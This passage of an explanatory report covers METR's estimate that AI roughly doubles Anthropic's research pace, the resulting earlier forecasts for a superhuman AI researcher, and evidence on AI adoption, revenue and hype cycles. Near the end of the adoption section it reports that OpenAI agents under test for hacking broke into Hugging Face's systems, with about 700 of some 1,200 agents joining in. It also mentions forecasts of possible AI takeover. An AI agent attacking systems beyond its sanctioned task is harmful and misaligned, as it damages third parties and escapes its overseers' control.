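That last result fits the earlier dispute over Mythos, which stood out much more against Anthropic's earlier models than against the rest of the industry. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its earlier models to the tests less than its rivals did. If the earlier growth was unusually slow and the proper baseline were 20% higher, the 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

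### Why METR credits AI

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic was already adding chips before October 2025, and a steady rise can't explain why progress sped up. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up. Such causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but METR thinks they can't explain why the speed-up has lasted.

The line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which points towards AI as the cause. The interviews also suggest a plausible mechanism. One researcher told METR that promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", a remark Rodriguez quotes. Interviewees told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

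METR tentatively estimated from this evidence that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is the most important number in the assessment and the hardest to check. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and which conclusions depended on the missing material. It says that the public must now rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret what they saw.

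Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so make the dangers worse. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

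METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, and found no significant ones over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments. This finding counts against the argument that research will run short of chips. But METR isn't confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks as it received new information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

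The index's focus on easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it thinks AECI has sometimes understated practical gains. In mathematics, for example, benchmark scores have not accelerated much, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Anthropic's own threshold

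The difference between a speed-up of 1.9 and one of 2 matters for Anthropic's safety commitments, though it would hardly matter for a forecast. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that meeting the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause. By that point the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

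In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the danger from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic stated in a new report that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

A private version of the August report expressed less certainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but then admitted that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Describing that number as "less than 2" was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

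METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and has not seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. But the policy compares the present rate with the fastest sustained earlier rate, while METR's baseline is an average over a period that may have been slow, so the ratio under the policy could be somewhat lower than METR's.

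In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic acknowledged in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress and the company's position under its policy.

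### The AI Futures Project moves its dates to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) first combined METR's two main estimates into one. If Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Adding them instead, and starting from a speed-up of 1.9, gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

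This 1.7 is for overall progress, including the contribution of computing power. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If software contributes half of progress, it has to improve 2.4 times as fast for the total to reach 1.7. With Greenblatt's exponent, that takes a labour uplift of nearly 5.

Less than three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026 was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs. The new figure is five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had previously seen a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. Now all of the forecasters think an SAR will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI better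 than top human experts at virtually every task will exist before 2028.

They reached these dates by several routes.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extending research taste in a straight line | Progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | The share of work that AI leads keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
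| Extending the gain in research speed per index point | Each further point helps research more than the last, as recently | July or December 2027 |
| Extending employees' self-reported uplift | Self-ratings keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Filtering the AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match the 1.7 in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The first method is the most informative because it doesn't assume that the feedback loop will strengthen. Someone who thinks AI's help has peaked could still accept a date in 2027, as long as the current pace lasts and research taste keeps up with it. The second condition matters a lot, because if taste improves only half as fast as performance on checkable tasks, a method that assumes taste will follow the recent trend will predict an SAR too early.

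The last method starts with thousands of runs of the group's existing model, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Lifland and colleagues discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate and looked at when the rest reached an SAR. In the remaining runs, AI's research taste typically reaches the level of a median researcher at an AI company by September 2026, and further automation then speeds up progress. The runs reach an SAR later if they must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because growth is then less steep than in most runs that match only the November estimate.

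Filtering in this way keeps only a small and unusual set of the model's runs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 reached 1.7 by November, and those runs share extreme values that also produce early dates. When a model assigns such a low probability to what then happens, its structure may be wrong, and in that case the few runs that matched are a poor guide to next year. The forecasters spend part of the update looking for such a mistake, but they call that analysis highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion. They also published quickly and warn that the calculations may contain errors.

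Most of the five methods in the table draw on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of those data, so a mistake there would move several dates at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it appears. Self-reported uplift produces the latest date, although it is the input that the 2025 trial gives most reason to think is too high. The forecasters think that the self-ratings may be too high, and that an exponential may be too cautious a projection of uplift.

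Forecast dates move earlier if the acceleration compounds. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. After the first year, all the later steps together take less than 12 months, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12. Cotra likewise writes that naively extrapolating compounding growth leads to superintelligence within a year. The steps keep shrinking this way only if each gain speeds up research by more than the next discovery slows it down (the condition on *r*), and a single ratio between two growth rates isn't enough to tell whether that holds.

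### How others reacted

Several researchers who had expected slower progress changed their minds. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, also an AI safety researcher, thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year.

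Paul Christiano's response drew particular attention because he had long argued for a gradual takeoff. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano gave three days of talks on the situation and then, in a podcast interview, predicted very rapid progress soon and a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His change of view shows how seriously an informed sceptic of sudden takeoffs takes the evidence, but it isn't separate evidence about Anthropic's pace.

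The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the scores can be read less dramatically, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run tends to produce a one-time jump. After accounting for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Growth at 1.9 times that trend adds 25.8 points in a year. Subtracting the 5.8 points leaves 20, which is about 1.5 times the old rate.

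Shlegeris replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which are the only evidence Anthropic left unredacted. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply weakens Ord's objection for anyone who trusts METR, but it can't rebut the objection using the public data alone.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, set out to cast doubt on METR's result with public data and came away convinced that the acceleration was real. He then questioned its cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the chips that train models from the chips that run researchers' experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the former. But if AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software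 progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that share by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He adds that the conclusion does not depend on this equation.

One could argue that AI also deserves credit for the extra chips, because Anthropic would have had less use for them without it. How to divide credit for the past year's speed-up between AI and chips is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters for what happens next. A software intelligence explosion requires research to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, whereas the speed-up Tadepalli describes continues only while Anthropic keeps buying computing power for experiments or moving it to them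 from other uses. A government could slow this speed-up by limiting that computing power, which Tadepalli considers a point in favour of such rules.

The two objections together would remove most of the surprise. The table treats the causes as factors that multiply, as in the calculation of 2^0.8.

| Overall pace compared with before | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 44% |
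|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low end of METR's range | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 1.4, Ord's reading | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 2, METR's central estimate | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| 3, the high end of METR's range | 2.41 | 1.62 |

With Ord's pace and the lower share, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.16, which is about what Greenblatt had expected before the report. METR's central estimates give a factor of 1.74, which the new dates are based on. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can choose between these figures with much confidence, because most of the evidence needed to do so is in the redacted pages.

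Zvi takes a position between the forecasters and their critics. He thinks the report mostly confirmed what AI companies had been saying, and that people who found it shocking should have moved their dates months earlier. But he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He points out that past measurements are noisy and that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a long way. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

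## Slow adoption and whether it limits a takeoff

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which describes the company's stock-market filing. According to US Census Bureau figures from October, only about 40% of American firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. Many sceptics of a fast takeoff consider the Census figure the better guide to the future, because they think a technology changes the world only as fast as ordinary organisations learn to use it.

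### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

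The argument divides progress into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations then change their procedures, structures and rules. Narayanan uses programming as an example in a slide presentation with the same title as the essay. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and in the last stage each person has software tailored to them.

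Faster invention may shorten the whole process very little, because each stage has its own speed. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. Suppose a method takes one year to invent, two more to become a reliable product, five to spread, and twelve for organisations to rebuild their work around it. If AI made invention instantaneous, the process would take 19 years instead of 20.

Concerns about safety and reliability slow the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), describe about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also describe a sepsis-detection tool from the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests,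 but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital with that experience has good reason to test the next tool slowly, even if it scores well on benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to show that the cars were safe in easy conditions before they could collect data in harder ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say their main argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think most benefits and risks come from using AI rather than developing it.

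### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The usual historical precedent for slow adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economist Paul David studied. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, summarises David's finding that inventors had developed the dynamo by the 1870s, but factory owners took nearly half a century to reorganise production around electricity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so owners could arrange the machines to suit the work.

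Other technologies have had similar delays. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam power took nearly 50 years to raise measured productivity in the United States. The economist Robert Solow observed in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains from computers arrived only in the late 1990s.

Productivity can even fall at first, which gives the "productivity J-curve" its name. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a week, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI. AI already makes the other ninety 5% more productive, but total output still falls to 94.5 units, so measured productivity drops by 5.5%. When the redesign is complete and everyone produces 20% more than at the start, output rises to 120 units.

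The J-curve implies that useful and useless technologies would both produce weak productivity figures at this stage, so these figures are poor evidence either that AI is useless or that large gains are coming. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* cites a prediction by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that implied American productivity growth more than 60% above its 2010s average of 1.1% a year. That rate, about 1.8%, would be excellent for a normal technology but would hardly show whether a takeoff was near.

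### How many firms use AI, and how much

The Census Bureau's survey is the most systematic measure of AI adoption in the United States. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a sample of 1.2 million. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services. By September 2025, between 7% and 13% of firms in each size group said yes. A widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show adoption falling among large companies.

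The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. A manufacturer that used AI only to write marketing emails could reasonably have answered no before the change and yes after it. Willison leaves a gap between the two series because joining them would show a jump that came partly from the new wording. Under the new question, AI use has risen steadily in every size group.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had attended the bank's training programme for small businesses. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a US Chamber of Commerce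 survey. The first row below comes from a Census working paper described in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article written with AI assistance.

| Survey | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census working paper, late 2025 to early 2026 | US firms | 18%, or 32% weighted by employment |
| Census survey, October 2026 | US firms with 20 to 49 employees | 23.8% |
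| Census survey, October 2026 | US firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| US Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | US small businesses | 66% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Firms in four countries | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small firms whose owners attended its programme | 86%, with 15% fully integrating it |

The choice of survey can make adoption look fast or slow, because the figure is 86% among owners who attended a business programme and 18% in the Census survey. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered, since owners who chose to attend such a programme are likely to be more interested in new tools than the average owner. The Census question also covers only the previous two weeks.

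Productivity depends more on how much people use AI than on how many people use it, and average use is low. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to a 2024 study that found a similar pattern. In that study, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of AI's share of working hours. By the same rule, 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week would raise productivity by just under 1%.

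A gain that small is easy to miss, and nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Both answers are typical of a normal technology in its early stages.

Firms are also starting to use AI for more central tasks. In the Goldman Sachs survey that The Tribune reports, the share of AI-using firms that applied AI to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Yet 84% of the owners using AI said it had not changed how many people they employ.

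A company that uses AI to produce more doesn't always sell more. Suppose AI lets a software company write three times as much code, but review and testing limit it to releasing 1.5 times as many products, and customers buy no more than before. The company would gain little. Weak demand wouldn't hold back an AI laboratory's research in the same way, because nobody has to buy its experiments. But the laboratory still has to turn code into finished experiments, so testing delays could slow it too.

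### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most quoted evidence of slow adoption is the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

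The 95% figure covers AI tools built or adapted for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter (5 out of 20) reached production, so 75% would be a better estimate of the failure rate, although it still includes pilots that were under way.

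General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same report. About 40% of organisations had deployed them, and employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work. The results support the narrower claim that companies in early 2025 struggled to fit custom AI tools into their existing processes. They can't show that the models were useless, and they are too old to be strong evidence about the agents of late 2026.

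### What customers pay

AI companies' revenue is evidence against slow adoption. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in all of 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Memorised answers can raise a model's benchmark scores, but customers who pay for it every month would soon notice if it wasn't useful.

Revenue can grow this fast while most firms barely use AI, because existing customers are spending much more. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Anthropic's total revenue over the past 12 months was about 13 times that of the 12 months before. If the two figures cover the same customers and periods, about two-thirds of revenue now comes from existing customers. Their increased spending wouldn't show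 up in a survey that records only whether a firm uses AI.

However, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) reports growth of 132% in the first quarter, 144% in the second and 47% in the third. If sustained for a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 35, and the third-quarter rate by 4.7. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company returned to an operating loss.

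In August, before these results came out, the AI Futures Project started using revenue as one of three ways to forecast automated coding. It found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. It expected Anthropic's revenue growth, then about tenfold a year, to slow soon, and assumed a rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Growth in the third quarter was slightly below that range.

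By the tenfold rule, a 47% rise in revenue should come with a gain of about 2.5 ECI points, less than the industry's usual 3.75 points a quarter. Yet that quarter fell within the period when METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. One quarter is too little evidence to overturn a long trend, but it shows that revenue can lag behind measured capability. Some of the models behind METR's estimate were unreleased, so customers could not pay for them.

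Readers of the forecast raised other objections below the AI Futures Project's post. Competition could hold prices down while models improve, and more pilots and supplier financing could raise revenue without any gain in capability. Early results for *AI 2027* also show that revenue is only a rough guide to AI's effect on research. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, laboratory revenue was at 80% of the scenario's prediction at one assessment, but the speed-up from AI was at only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is therefore strong evidence that some customers find AI useful, but weak evidence of how close AI is to doing research alone.

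### Why a takeoff needs few adopters

In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that the two looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

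These figures show that individuals can adopt AI quickly without their institutions, but not that the institutions have changed how they work. David's factories suggest that most of the productivity gain comes from that change. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot is more like a factory owner who bought a single electric motor without rearranging the building.

The group's better argument is that a takeoff doesn't depend on most institutions. In *AI 2027*, the adopters who matter are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories matter first because their use of AI speeds up AI research. They face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can start using a new model as soon as it works. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic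 Files Its S-1* (2026) describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

In one case, official adoption also came earlier than in the scenario. The US Department of Defense signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, a step that *AI 2027* had placed in late 2026. The contracts don't show how much soldiers or analysts use the technology, though, and in the scenario itself, integration is slow after that point.

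If the laboratories are the adopters who matter, slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against a takeoff being under way. It could even make one harder to notice. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argued that ordinary users had stopped noticing better models because existing ones already answered their everyday questions well enough, while the main advances were in coding agents that most people never used. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded to METR's report by saying that outsiders find it hard to judge how fast research is moving because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

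Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will automate AI research in a single sudden step, and expect its role to grow gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but points out that exponential curves are continuous too and "just grow very very fast". They therefore disagree about how fast progress will be, which adoption figures for banks and hospitals can't settle.

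### Where outside adoption still matters

A laboratory that automates its own research still has to pay for computing power. Anthropic's filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company can meet these commitments only if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

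The longer a takeoff lasts, the more a shortfall in sales would matter. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its spending on computing power and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion for that period. At that rate, the $131 billion would pay for more than five years of computing with no sales. If these costs kept growing more than fourfold a year, it would last about 14 months.

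These figures leave out salaries and other costs, but they show why a lack of customers would not easily stop a one-year takeoff. AI companies already have much of the money for it. A takeoff lasting five or ten years would depend on revenue from customers throughout. Slow adoption would therefore delay a slow takeoff more than a fast one, which widens the range of possible outcomes and moves the average date back.

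A loss of revenue would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose computing power and software each contribute half of progress, and disappointing sales halve the growth of computing power. Progress would then continue at three-quarters of its previous pace, and a milestone two years away would take two years and eight months. The actual delay would be longer, since researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments.

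The supply of chips and electricity also depends on companies outside the laboratories. METR's tentative finding that Anthropic faces no major bottleneck covers only the next 12 months. Over longer periods, the forecasters' own expectations depend on wider adoption. Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the AI Futures Project's model predicted in August, mainly because he thought AI would help design and produce hardware and automate the wider economy. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought automating hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

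Both adjustments assume that chip designers, equipment makers and builders will adopt AI quickly. If these industries reorganise as slowly as factories did after the dynamo, the adjustments mostly disappear and a long takeoff becomes more likely again. Chip designers may adopt it quickly, since much of their work is software. A power company has less to gain from faster design alone, because it still has to get permits, order transformers and connect new plants to the grid.

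Real-world data may be the most serious limit, because neither money nor chips can fully replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new knowledge in medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies shouldn't allow AI developers to scale up these experiments quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that this assumes AI will continue to learn slowly. Teenagers can learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, and some drive passably after 10 to 20 hours, so in principle a machine could learn from far less data than self-driving cars have used.

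The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a teenager has already spent well over a decade learning how objects and people move. But it does show that the process need not take two decades. A model that already understood the world well might need little practice to learn a new skill. The AI Futures Project adds that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a better learner could extract a lot. This answers the concern about the amount of data well, but it also implies that outside use may help capability grow, since the conversations exist only because so many people have adopted the product.

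A company can produce much of the data it needs for AI research by running experiments on its own chips, but much of the data for law, management or medicine belongs to other organisations or doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Slow adoption should therefore delay a superhuman AI researcher less than it delays AI that exceeds people at every cognitive task. In the original takeoff forecast, the move from AI research to all other fields took only about 25 days at the starting multiplier, and an outside bottleneck would change the forecast's dates most at this step. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make timelines "a bit" longer, especially where companies can't rely on synthetic data.

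### Delayed capability and delayed impact

Safety rules can also delay the use of a capable AI, for reasons unrelated to learning. Suppose human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and a regulator wants 95% confidence that a new self-driving system does no worse. Even if the system never has a fatal crash, it needs about 300 million test miles to show this. A system only slightly safer than human drivers would need many more, because it would have some fatal crashes during testing. The rule delays the technology's impact, but the capability exists before testing begins.

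Most of the adoption evidence concerns delays of this kind. Firms are slow to reorganise, managers don't trust agents with important work, and most executives have yet to see any effect on productivity. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that Claude Mythos Preview's record time horizon would not by itself lead American companies to hand over control. This is good evidence that employment and economic growth will change later than benchmark charts suggest. Slow adoption affects when a superhuman AI researcher arrives only through the money, hardware and data that outside users provide.

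The distinction also limits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks come mainly from deployment. The claim holds for a faulty sepsis predictor, which harms nobody until a hospital installs it. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had adopted the agents for that work. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

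## Hype cycles and the record of the forecasts

Governments and investors have lost faith in AI twice before. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI researchers had delivered little of what they had promised, and both Britain and the United States cut funding. The boom of the 1980s depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Some of them saved their owners a lot of money, but they were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. People in the field call the periods of low funding and interest after each boom AI winters.

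Many sceptics of a fast takeoff expect a third AI winter. In both earlier booms, able researchers extrapolated too far from real successes. Today the people with the best information work for companies that need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and predicting that AI will soon do most work helps them raise the money. Independent forecasters depend on figures from those companies and often know the people who work there. Lifland's account of his own forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives some support to this worry. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who expected AI soon were more likely to join the field. In mid-2024 he moved his median for human-level AI from 2038 to 2035, partly, he thinks, because he was spending time around people who expected it sooner.

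### Marcus, scenarios and GPT-5

Gary Marcus reviewed *AI 2027* in May 2025 and called it a work of fiction rather than science. He objected that the plot needs many uncertain things to happen on schedule, and that such stories help AI companies raise money. Psychologists have also found that added detail can make a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although adding a condition can't make an event more likely.

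Lifland agrees that most details of the story are unlikely. In the AXRP interview he said that the authors gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals their fictional AI develops, and chose them because a story needs specific goals. That choice doesn't affect the dates, since the AI could have had other goals in the same year, but a sequence of uncertain delays does. If a writer gives each step its most likely duration, the whole story usually runs too fast, because a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Suppose each of ten steps has a 50% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking six. Using the most likely durations, the story lasts 10 months, but the average is 23. Readers made this point in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025). Lifland replied that the authors had partly followed what felt most likely at each point and partly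 aimed for a plausible overall course.

GPT-5 seemed to confirm the sceptics' view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged very high expectations before its release in August 2025, and at the launch he compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users found it disappointing, and some complained so much about losing the older GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back within days. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

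The reaction was a fair judgment of OpenAI's marketing but a poor measure of progress. People had expected a break from the trend, but METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the existing trend. The launch also did not show that larger training runs had stopped working. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, and the AI Futures Project reports a common guess that GPT-5 used the same base model as GPT-4o.

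Commercial incentives explain why a company makes a claim, but they don't show whether it is false. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* assessed the prediction on its merits and expected it to prove clearly false by the middle of that year, though it said AI might by then make research engineering about twice as fast. Incentives can also push a company to claim too little. Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, and a higher figure would have triggered its own safety commitments.

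### Gartner's hype cycle

People who say that AI is "at the top of the hype cycle" usually mean a curve that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. On this curve, expectations rise after a technology first attracts attention, reach a "peak of inflated expectations" and fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They then recover slowly to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner placed generative AI near the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025.

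The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle shows expectations, so the curve doesn't directly predict what a technology can do. It has also been a poor description of expectations. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, went through Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found more than 200 technologies, about 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as expected. The Economist made a similar check in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle. Many spread widely without a crash. It estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed the academic research in 2016 and also found inconsistent evidence for the model.

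These checks are imperfect because they depend on judgments about what counts as a breakthrough and how to measure excitement. But they count against both popular uses of the curve, by sceptics to argue that high excitement must lead to a crash and by optimists to argue that a recovery will follow a crash. The curve also doesn't predict timing, because a technology can stay near the peak for one year or for five.

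### What a crash would and wouldn't show

Share prices depend on interest rates, how much profit investors expect and who they think will earn it. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value. Over roughly the same years, the proportion of American adults using the internet rose from about half to about three-fifths. Investors had been wrong about how much particular companies would earn and how soon, but the technology continued to improve and spread.

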